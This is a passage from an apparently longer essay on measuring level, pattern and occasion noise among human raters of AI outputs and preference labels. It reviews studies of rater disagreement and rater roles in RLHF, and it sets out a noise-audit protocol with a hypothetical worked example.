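In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured level noise and part of the pattern noise in a crossed design. Eight language models summed up sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion. Every rater scored all eight models' emojis for the same 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 scores.

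| Source of variance | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | Level noise |
| Sentence-by-rater | 22.9% | A rater's reaction to a sentence, whichever model wrote the emojis |
| Model-by-rater | About 3% | A rater's liking for one model's emojis |
| Residual | 32.6% | A rater's reaction to one particular summary, and momentary slips |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Sentences whose summaries all raters scored higher or lower |
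| Sentence-by-model | About 5% | Summaries that all raters found unusually good or bad |

The two approximate shares follow from the other figures Sadab and Sakhawat report. None of the shares includes the average differences between the eight models. In a separate calculation, those differences account for only 0.7 per cent of the total variation in scores.

The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which gives level noise of about 0.75 points. Noise of all kinds makes up about 88 per cent of the variance in the table, and a third of that noise is level noise. Level noise made up a similar share of the noise among the American federal judges.

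Even so, differences in harshness explain only a small part of the raters' poor agreement. The reliability of a single score was 0.116, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores would raise reliability only to about 0.17, because the raters also disagreed about which summaries were better.

Because each rater scored each summary only once, the residual combines lasting reactions with slips. The sentence-by-rater share may also contain some occasion noise. If a rater scored all eight summaries of a sentence in a row, misreading the sentence would have affected all eight scores and looked like a lasting reaction. Stable pattern noise could therefore account for up to about 59 per cent of the variance.

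The estimate of level noise is also very uncertain, because it depends on only three averages. Thousands of scores establish how harsh these three raters are without showing how harsh a fourth would be. If raters' averages follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 points to more than 2, and 2 is the maximum possible on a five-point scale. The true share of variance could be closer to 10 per cent than to 29, or it could be well over half.

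All three raters were university-educated and of similar age, and Sadab and Sakhawat accept that a larger and more varied panel might show less variance between raters. Choosing emojis for a sentence may also depend more on taste than answering a factual question does, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for AI answers in general.

### Why removing one rater changed the winner

With all three raters included, Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest average score. Removing the first rater put Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku first. Removing the third put Mistral Large first and Claude 3 Haiku last. Gemma stayed first when the second rater was removed.

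These changes came from raters' preferences for particular models. Level noise cannot explain them, because a harsh rater who scores all eight models lowers all their averages equally. The preferences account for about 3 per cent of the variance in single scores, but they do not average out as a rater scores more sentences. Their standard deviation is about 0.26 points, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, they found no significant differences between the models. In the usual analysis, which does not account for the choice of raters, 19 of the 28 pairs of models had differed significantly.

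Much of the raters' preference for particular models came from how many emojis the models used. Each extra emoji raised one rater's scores by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's. The models averaged between 2.6 and 4.95 emojis per sentence, a difference of nearly 0.8 points in the first rater's scores. This reaction held over hundreds of different summaries, so it is unlikely to be a series of slips, but only repeating the ratings on another day could show how long it lasts.

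### Sources of disagreement in preference labels

Liking longer answers also affects which of two answers a rater chooses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes of disagreement in two data sets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released before HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the two scores as the preference.

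Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These made up 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figures include pairs with high disagreement, which the published data leave out. Data cleaning probably explains part of the gap between these kappas and the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, although the projects also differed in their raters and scales.

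Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten sources of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each set. A pair could have several sources, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Class | Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
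| Style | Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Numbered points or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense poems about refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets | 16% | 0% |
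| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether a garbled sum can be solved | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and faulty output | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual tastes rather than their mistakes, but the evidence is not strong enough to show this. They inferred the sources of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking raters for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. If one answer is much longer, length could explain the disagreement, but raters also agree on many pairs in which one answer is longer. A rater without a settled view might also prefer detail one day and brevity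 the next. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a more general taxonomy of disagreement, separates systematic from random variation, but researchers can't tell the two apart by reading the answers alone.

The percentages are also rough. The three researchers agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a figure of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 points.

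Raters are most likely to hold firm, opposite views on pairs where they had significant preferences for different answers. These made up 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected repeated judgements and found that strong preferences are not always stable.

Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for keywords. Words associated with correctness appeared in 49.4 per cent of explanations, words associated with coherence in 49.5 per cent and words associated with length in 31.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found errors in only 14 to 24 per cent of diverging pairs. Correctness may therefore matter less in disagreements than in ordinary choices, although the two methods are too different for a firm conclusion.

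The weight raters give to length also depends on their instructions. Words associated with length appeared in 38.0 per cent of explanations for code, compared with 31.3 per cent for general requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to guidelines requiring raters to check whether the code had enough comments. Some apparently lasting personal tastes may therefore change with the guidelines.

A rater's steady preference can count as level noise or pattern noise, depending on what the label records. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters chose between pairs of stories, and the analysis allowed for the possibility that some raters favoured the reasoning model's stories throughout. This tendency is level noise if the label records whether the rater chose that model's story, but stable pattern noise if the label records whether the rater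 chose the first or second story and the order varies.

### When principles conflict

Project guidelines often contain several principles, and when these favour different answers, raters have to decide which matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much discretion this leaves raters. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles from an earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, or whether neither did. They applied this to two safety data sets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data and PKU-SafeRLHF.

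The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer, or at least one did and none opposed it. Buyl and colleagues call the second case a consensus, and they call a rater's choice arbitrary if it goes against the consensus. Raters made arbitrary choices in 28.9 per cent of consensus cases in HH and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

That label is too strong, because the HH raters were not working from these 21 principles. Anthropic let them decide what "harmful" meant, so a rater who opposed the consensus may have been following a principle that was not on the list. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, mainly because the consensus was based on its own judgements.

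When principles conflicted in HH, raters tended to prioritise rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

This does not show whether individual raters have different priorities, because Buyl and colleagues treated all the human labels in a data set as if they came from one rater. A principle may win 60 per cent of its conflicts because some raters consistently side with it and others consistently side against it, which is stable pattern noise, or because each rater sides with it 60 per cent of the time.

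### Two consistent readings of "helpful"

Buyl and colleagues illustrate competing principles with a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One rater may take "helpful" to mean giving as much information as possible, and prefer an answer that lists the likely causes. Another may take it to mean protecting the user's health, and prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor. Each rater could compare the same two answers a month later and make the same choice.

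If the two readings favour different answers in 30 of 100 pairs, the raters will disagree on the same 30 pairs every time they judge them. If the only check is to show each rater the same pairs again, both will appear completely reliable and the disagreement will go unnoticed.

Comparing the raters would show a lasting difference between them, but not its cause. One of them might make the same mistake every time because of a false belief about fatigue. To find out whether they understand "helpful" differently, the project has to ask for their reasons or write pairs on which the two readings favour different answers. Even then, whether either rater is wrong depends on what the project wants the labels to measure.

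Raters can also interpret the same request differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Two raters with different events in mind could choose different answers every time without either being careless.

In their experiment, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more raters. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that people with different points of view can support several answers to the same prompt.

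However, raters accepted 65 per cent of the answers (625 of 963). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79 per cent figure therefore shows mainly that the raters accepted most answers. Their written reasons are better evidence of different readings, and some reflect coherent local or cultural points of view.

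### What raters' backgrounds predict

Raters' age, gender and country predict only a small part of the stable differences between them, so a project can't use these traits to anticipate most of those differences. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight data sets in which people judged images, texts or chatbot conversations, mostly for safety or offensiveness. They first modelled how much raters differed in average severity. Then they added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model and measured how much the unexplained variance between raters fell.

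Accounting for demographic data reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25 per cent. Level noise is the square root of that variance, so it fell by less than 3 per cent. In DICES-990, where 119 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of chatbot conversations, demographic data reduced the variance by 7.4 per cent. Adding the raters' cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values in international surveys, reduced the remaining variance by another 6.5 per cent. Together, the demographic and cultural data explained about 13 per cent of the variance between raters in DICES-990.

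In PRISM, demographic data explained 2.7 per cent of the variance between raters, and adding cultural zones raised the total to about 4 per cent. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants wrote their own opening prompts, which makes this result harder to interpret. A participant who asked about dangerous subjects may have received less safe replies than one who asked for recipes. Some of the variance between raters may therefore come from what they asked rather than how severely they judged the replies.

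Raters' attitudes may predict their judgements better than demographic data do. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' moral values and individual behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographic groups did. The factors that explained about 40 per cent of the federal judges' level noise were also mostly beliefs. Age, gender and ethnicity explain a far smaller share in the safety data, though the two studies measured very different judgements.

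A rater's background can strongly affect judgements of particular items even if it has little effect on average severity. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries by whether their values were more secular or traditional, and whether they emphasised self-expression or survival. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive group found a text attacking the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive group did. Across most of the data sets, roughly 10 per cent of items were probably unsafe according to only one group. With so few raters per group, chance will produce some of these splits. Under a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3 per cent.

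Much of the difference between raters that demographic data don't explain still appears to be lasting. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how individual raters would judge a text. Models trained with a rater's identification number usually predicted better than models given the rater's age, gender and similar details, and adding those details to the number did not help. The number contains no information about the person, so it can help only if a rater's earlier labels form a pattern that carries over to new texts. However, the raters in this study judged single texts and did not choose between two AI answers.

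Researchers can look for such patterns in existing data without asking anyone to repeat a judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes a method that randomly splits each participant's conversations into two halves and estimates in each half how strongly a feature of an answer, such as its length, affects that participant's ratings. If participants who reward the feature more than others in one half also do so in the other, the difference is probably stable, because slips in one half should be unrelated to slips in the other. The method misses reactions to features the researchers did not list, and a temporary preference can look like a lasting one if all the conversations took place within a few days.

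## When a lasting difference between raters is an error

Repeated judgements can show that one rater consistently prefers long answers and another short ones, but not whether either rater is wrong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat such differences as a flaw wherever judges should be interchangeable. Many researchers who work with language data reply that more than one label for an item can be right. Which view is stronger depends largely on what the raters in a project are meant to do.

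### Unwanted variability or human label variation

Kahneman told Nesterak that variability is unwanted mainly where an organisation wants to decide "with one voice". Its decision-makers may not want that. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its earlier level and the judges were happier, because they feel that "their individual sense of justice is the measuring instrument". Defendants also have a stake in sentencing, so the judges' satisfaction does not settle whether the variability was unwanted.

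In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation". She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. For example, if one person asks whether everything is OK and another replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," readers can reasonably differ over whether that means yes or no. Plank accepts that a single correct label makes sense for a question such as the capital of Italy, and she keeps a separate category for errors, such as lapses of attention. Her argument builds on *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, which treats differing labels as a range of reasonable interpretations.

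Researchers who treat variation among labels as meaningful often call their approach perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may weight raters unequally but still produces one label per item, from a strong form, which keeps the distribution of labels. Chua and colleagues warn that a project can record diverse preferences and still lose them if it trains towards a single target.

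Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that labelling projects often confuse two meanings of "bias". Suppose nine raters find a remark harmless, but a tenth, who belongs to the group it targets, recognises it as a slur. If we treat the average label as the truth, the tenth rater's label is biased in the statistical sense because it is far from that average. But that rater may know more than the other nine. This is consistent with the book's mathematics, because scatter alone does not show who is right.

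The two sides therefore disagree less than their different terms make it seem. Both accept that slips are errors and that some variety is valuable. But a project can't determine which of its raters' differences to keep from the phrases "unwanted variability" and "plausible variation" alone.

### Three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) offers a way to decide whether a lasting difference between raters is an error. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training an assistant on preference labels. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

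In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should choose as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

Raters in the evidence role may know something that the designers do not. They can supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, or about public opinion, such as whether people find an expression offensive. For public opinion, a representative group can report their own views, or people who judge it well can estimate what others think. Coyne classifies Anthropic's HH data as evidence because its raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

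Raters' authority to settle a question depends on who they are. A representative group can settle it as a small legislature would, without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority. The group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by its decisions. Few existing data sets come from sufficiently representative raters.

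Coyne's roles do not come with a division into level, pattern and occasion noise, but they imply one:

| Role | What a label should match | Lasting differences between raters | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' choice | Errors by anyone who departs from that choice | All variability between labels |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Errors by anyone who is wrong, possibly the majority | All variability between labels |
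| Evidence about public opinion, from raters' own views | The rater's own view | The information that the project wants | Occasion noise, and chance in who joins the sample |
| Evidence about public opinion, from raters' estimates | The actual state of opinion | Errors by anyone who misjudges it | All variability between labels |
| Authority | The rater's considered vote | Legitimate votes | Occasion noise, and chance in which raters decide a pair |

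Inter-rater agreement is therefore a sensible check on quality only in some roles. Coyne recommends it for extension and for evidence about facts, where raters should converge on a common standard. When the aim is to collect a cross-section of opinion, there is no reason to expect raters to converge, and dismissing those who disagree with the majority discards the information the project was meant to collect. Intra-rater agreement is useful in every role, because a label that the same rater would change tomorrow is a weaker guide to the designers' choice, the fact or the rater's own view.

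Some roles can be combined. If designers want their assistant to follow public opinion on what is offensive, raters extend the designers' judgement by supplying evidence about the public. A jury has authority and supplies evidence about the facts. But Coyne considers authority incompatible with extension, because selecting raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that gives their votes authority.

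Projects seldom tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take this as a request to apply company policy and another as a request for a personal opinion. They might then disagree consistently even if they held the same opinion of every answer. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement rates.

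An experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), which Fleisig and colleagues describe, makes this plausible. The researchers asked some people whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constituted one, so changing the question's purpose was enough to change the labels.

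### One pair of answers in each role

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how to tell a four-year-old that her hamster has died. Answer A suggests saying plainly that the hamster has died and will not come back, and answer B suggests saying that it has gone to live on a farm. Of 100 raters, 70 choose A and 30 choose B, and each makes the same choice again a month later. The raters show no sign of occasion noise, and the whole difference between them is lasting.

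If the raters are applying the designers' judgement and the designers put truthfulness first, A is correct and 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the designers put comfort first, B is correct and 70 per cent are wrong. The project can explain its policy better or replace the raters who still depart from it.

The labels might be used as evidence about a fact, such as which explanation leaves children less distressed a month later. That question has an answer even if nobody knows it, so either the 30 or the 70 are mistaken. A large majority is reassuring only if raters tend to be right and do not share the same misconception. If most of them hold the same false belief about young children, recruiting more raters will only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Labels from people who have studied bereaved children would deserve more weight.

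The question could also be which answer parents prefer. If the 100 raters are a random sample of parents who report their own preferences, nobody has made an error. Their answers suggest that about 70 per cent of parents prefer A, with a margin of error of about ±9 points. Recording only that A won would discard much of this information. If each rater instead estimates what most parents prefer, and most do prefer A, the 30 who chose B are wrong.

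In the authority role, a representative group decides whether an assistant should suggest comforting untruths to parents. A wins by 70 votes to 30. The 30 who chose B were outvoted but made no mistake, and designers who favour B have agreed to accept the outcome. Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable starting point but notes that a project may need to give extra weight to a minority whose preferences differ greatly from the majority's.

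Legitimate differences between raters can make a project's verdict depend on who happens to receive the pair, even though no rater has erred. If only one of these raters judges the pair, B wins 30 per cent of the time. If three raters decide by majority, B still wins 22 per cent of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7). The book's criticism of noise therefore still applies to small panels, even when the project's organisers welcome differences between individual raters.

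### Disagreement without a point of view

Disagreement does not by itself show that each rater has a legitimate perspective. Suppose that two raters compare two almost identical ways of breaking the news about the hamster, and each chooses at random. They will disagree half the time. A researcher who saw only one round could easily conclude that one rater prefers brevity and the other warmth. Repeating the task would show no lasting difference between them.

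In Abercrombie and colleagues' four language tasks, raters disagreed with themselves about 77 per cent as often as with one another. Plank's definition covers some of this inconsistency, since she lists a rater's uncertainty among the sources of plausible variation. Uncertainty can be informative, because it may show that two answers are almost equally good. But treating each momentary choice as a point of view does nothing to help a project represent different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues' "non-attitudes", which reflect no preference at all, are an extreme case of such choices.

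### Stable mistakes

A lasting difference between raters can still be an error. If a project asks which answer is less likely to cause harm and one rater overlooks the word "less", she will pick the more dangerous answer every time. Her intra-rater agreement will be perfect, but she will be wrong on every pair where one answer is more dangerous than the other. This is an error in all three roles, even that of a representative with authority, because she answered a different question from the one the project asked.

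Fleisig and colleagues mention a less extreme, real example. Venezuelan workers who labelled images made apparent errors because some words in their instructions covered slightly different sets of objects in English and Spanish. A disagreement with this cause could last for the whole project without reflecting any difference in values. Fleisig and colleagues point to clear-cut control items, on which researchers assume that no reasonable disagreement is possible, as a way to find such misunderstandings.

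A rater can also consistently misapply their own standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of someone who considers sarcasm offensive but tends to miss subtle cases. It also warns against treating stable groups of like-minded raters as proof that several views are valid. Raters may agree because they share a shortcut, such as paying too much attention to matching words, or because they learned from the same examples. Experts and novices could also form two stable groups when only the experts are right.

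Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, show that raters can be recognised from their responses, but not which rater is correct. They used labels and written explanations from four people who had judged whether one sentence followed from another. After they reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier identified who wrote a single response 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. With the average of 50 responses by the same person, its accuracy rose to 96.4 per cent.

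Some of this regularity comes from writing style. One of the four raters wrote the longest explanations, and another used words such as "may" and "might" most often and made the most references to themselves. The four also differed in how often they used each label, so style does not explain all of it. But the rater who overlooked "less" would be just as easy to recognise.

### Unstable choices that carry information

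The opposite mistake is to dismiss a choice because the rater might reverse it. Suppose a rater would choose answer A 75 per cent of the time. If the rater repeats the comparison, the second choice will contradict the first more than a third of the time, but a single label still matches the rater's usual preference 75 per cent of the time. The majority of three independent judgements matches it 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 90 per cent.

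How often a rater reverses their choice also indicates how strong their preference is. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who chooses A 75 per cent of the time has a score gap of 1.1 between the two options, while one who chooses A 95 per cent of the time has a gap of 2.9. If both raters always picked their favourite, their labels would be identical and wouldn't show whose preference was stronger.

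How useful an unstable choice is still depends on the rater's role. If the rater is applying the designers' judgement and the designers prefer A, this rater gets it right three times in four. If the rater is voting as a representative, B is a poor record of their usual view, and the project should ask them again before counting it. A label gives no information about which answer the rater prefers only if they choose each answer half the time.

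### When the designers disagree

The extension role seems to need a single standard, which designers may not have. Coyne assumes that designers' preferences are "relatively homogeneous" and that a project can treat disagreement as statistical noise. But in Stiennon and colleagues' summary project, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A rater who chose exactly like a typical researcher on those summaries would narrowly miss the 75 per cent cutoff that OpenAI later used to screen raters for InstructGPT.

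If the designers disagree because they overlook things, the majority view of several designers is a better standard than the view of any one. If they hold lasting, opposite views, calling the majority view the designers' judgement hides the fact that some of them reject it, so the organisation has to choose a policy. Until it does, raters have no shared judgement to extend to the pairs in dispute, and it makes little sense to penalise them for choosing either answer.

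Hiring experts may not resolve disagreement between raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, attributes experts' disagreement to the frameworks and norms they work from. It also cites earlier research in which expert labels often failed to resolve disagreements among ordinary raters and added new ones based on professional perspective.

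The objection limits the extension role but does not rule it out. Designers can disagree about an answer's tone and still agree that it should not invent a medicine dose. Coyne recommends separating such qualities and giving each its own process and its own role for raters. He would usually leave style to the designers, factual accuracy to knowledgeable raters and political controversies to a representative group. He adds that the same question of who should decide arises when weighing these qualities against one another.

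### Asking raters to review their reasons

Repeating a judgement shows whether a rater's choice changes, but not which choice was the mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to find out by asking for reasons and returning to them later. Four people, one of them a lead author, judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 combinations of label and reason.

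At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each item, but not who had given them. They judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still approved their own reason, and counted the other labels as plausible variation.

One item in the review concerned Jesuits in Asia who made little effort to convert local people. A rater had written that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with Jesuits. All four raters rejected this reason, including the one who wrote it, so it was almost certainly a slip. In another item, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and raters had to judge whether inserts could cost as much as $5. One rater first called this a contradiction and later withdrew the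 reason. The review counted the label as an error, even though two of the other three raters accepted the reason.

| Which labels count | Labels and reasons remaining | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose author still approved the reason | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels whose reason at least two of the other three raters approved | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

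The raters withdrew about 11 per cent of their reasons. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 (15 per cent) met the definition of an error. Removing the withdrawn labels reduced disagreement from 65 to 50 per cent of the level expected by chance, so slips that the raters recognised explain some of their disagreement, but not most of it. The items came from cases on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these shares do not apply to labelling in general.

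The alpha of 0.69 is weaker evidence that the review removed errors, because discarding labels that other raters reject will usually raise agreement whether or not the labels were mistaken. Other raters' opinions were also a poor guide to whether the people who gave a label would stand by it. Of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from others, only 47 counted as errors, since at least one person who had given each of the other 53 still stood by it.

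A withdrawn reason was not necessarily wrong. The raters saw everyone's reasons during the review, so some may have deferred to a more persuasive colleague. Others may have been stricter that day and might have approved the same reason a week later. A third round would have shown how stable the reviews were.

Raters' approval of their own labels also has limits as evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed the reviews and found that raters were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, with odds about a third lower. The paper interprets this as a sign that raters saw their choices as coherent even when others disagreed. But almost any label is also easier to defend when the sentence is ambiguous.

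The evidence is mixed for the reanalysis's conclusion that individual standards describe the data better than a single shared truth. The largest source of variance was how strict people were as reviewers (1.16), which is level noise and can occur even when people share the same idea of the truth. Differences between items came next (0.94). The tendency of particular reviewers to approve particular people's labels, the best sign of shared interpretations, contributed much less (0.23). That figure also includes people reviewing their own work, so some of it may reflect loyalty to their own reasons.

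Written reasons are useful even without a second round. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the reasons from the same data into eight types, such as missing information or background knowledge. When all four raters chose the same label, their types of reason overlapped by 0.76 on average, where 1 means identical types. When they split two against two, the overlap was still 0.56. For example, two raters might both observe that the first sentence does not mention something, but only one calls the second sentence a contradiction. A clearer guideline might resolve their disagreement about which label that observation justifies.

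Agreement can hide differences in the same way. In preference data, two raters may choose the same answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it is short. They will disagree when the accurate answer is the longer one.

A later study, *EVADE* (2025), uses language models to write and check such reasons. This could make the method cheaper, but a model's check cannot replace a rater's own review for learning whether that rater still holds the view.

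Raters of AI answers might withdraw more or less than 11 per cent of their reasons, because judging whether one sentence follows from another is a different task from choosing the better answer. The method's usefulness also depends on the rater's role. If raters report their own views or vote as representatives, a label they withdraw on reflection is a good candidate for removal. If they supply evidence about a fact or extend the designers' judgement, their continued approval is not enough to show that a label is right. The rater who overlooked the word "less" would still approve all her choices a month later. But if she had written "this one is more dangerous" beside each choice, anyone who compared her reasons with the instructions could spot the mistake.

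## How to run a noise audit of preference labels

To measure how much of the disagreement in its preference labels is noise, a project needs several raters to judge the same pairs independently, and each rater to judge every pair twice. Few labelling teams collect the second judgements. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Eight of the ten looked through some of the labels to see whether they seemed right, seven calculated inter-rater agreement and four compared labels with reference answers. Very few had measured intra-rater agreement, which is how consistently a rater judges the same item again, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

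The ten interviewees all held research jobs in North America, so they may not be typical of commercial labelling teams. Several knew that high agreement does not make labels correct, but they still aimed for it because outsiders expect it.

A team that relies on agreement alone may fix the wrong problem. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of faulty labels: a rater ignores the instructions, the instructions are unclear, the material lacks necessary information, the label depends on personal values, or the wrong kind of person (or an AI system) supplies it. Retraining raters can help with the first cause but not with the second or third. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay many raters, even when the task was probably at fault.

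### The protocol in *Noise*

The appendix of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book describes an audit for an organisation whose staff all make the same kind of judgement. According to The Uncertainty Project's summary, *Noise Audit*, the organisation starts by appointing a project manager, experts in the judgement and a senior sponsor accountable for its quality. The experts write cases realistic enough for people to trust the results. They also prepare a questionnaire about which facts mattered most, for participants to fill in after judging all the cases.

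Before the study begins, the team shows the cases to the organisation's leaders, invites objections and asks them to commit to accepting the results. It also asks them how much disagreement they expect between two judges and how much they would tolerate. Recording their answers makes it harder for anyone to say afterwards that the result was obvious.

The participants then judge all the cases during the same period, such as half a day, without contact with one another. The team tells them the exercise is a study of decision-making, avoids the phrase "noise audit" and promises not to share individual answers. Finally, the team calculates level and pattern noise, looks for causes in the questionnaires and recommends changes.

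Each participant judges each case only once, so this protocol cannot separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. An audit of preference labels needs at least one more round.

### Adapting the protocol to preference labels

Before collecting any data, the team should write down the raters' role and what a label should match, and explain both to the raters, because the role affects what the results mean. Asking raters to choose the answer that the guidelines favour is a different task from asking them to choose the answer they would rather receive, and one audit should not mix the two.

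The team can draw pairs at random from the project's recent work instead of inventing cases. A random sample includes near-ties in their usual proportion, and leaving them out would make the raters look more reliable than they are. The team can add extra pairs of a rare kind, such as medical questions, and give each one less weight in the overall figures. It should also draw the raters at random from those who do the work, because the most experienced ones may disagree less.

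Every rater works alone and judges every pair, with the usual guidelines, software and time limits. The software randomizes which answer appears first, separately for each rater.

Some weeks later, the raters judge the same pairs again with the positions swapped. Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed interval between the two rounds. Two to four weeks seems reasonable, since raters may remember the pairs if the gap is shorter, and their standards may change if it is longer. Mixing the old pairs with new ones makes the old ones harder to recognise. The team can also ask raters after each choice whether they remember the pair, then check whether their choices were more consistent on remembered pairs.

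The team should add pairs with a known answer, such as two replies that differ only in a date the team has checked. It should analyse their labels separately, since easy pairs would raise the agreement rates. If the correct reply is the longer one in half of these pairs and the shorter one in the rest, the team can also test whether raters share a preference for length.

Short written reasons help explain why a rater's choice changed between rounds. A rater who praises one answer's detail in the first round and the other's brevity in the second has changed criteria. One who writes "more accurate" both times but picks different answers has probably misread something. Explaining a choice takes time and may alter it, so the team could ask for reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, using the same pairs in both rounds.

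In a third round, the team tests whether stable differences persist when the raters have new information. It can clarify the instructions or show each rater a colleague's reasons for the opposite choice. Some raters may defer to the colleague, so the team should ask them again later without showing the reasons. Labels from this round are not independent, so they don't belong in the agreement rates.

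### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, 10 raters each label 200 pairs of answers on two occasions, which gives 4,000 labels. The sample contains 80 pairs from factual questions, 80 from open-ended requests and 40 near-ties, where the reward model gave both answers almost the same score. Raters cannot declare a tie.

If 7 of the 10 raters choose answer A and 3 choose answer B, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairings of raters disagree. Over 200 pairs of answers and two occasions, raters disagree in 5,040 of 18,000 pairings, or 28 per cent. Raters also judged a pair of answers for a second time in 2,000 cases, and changed their choice in 400 of them, or 20 per cent.

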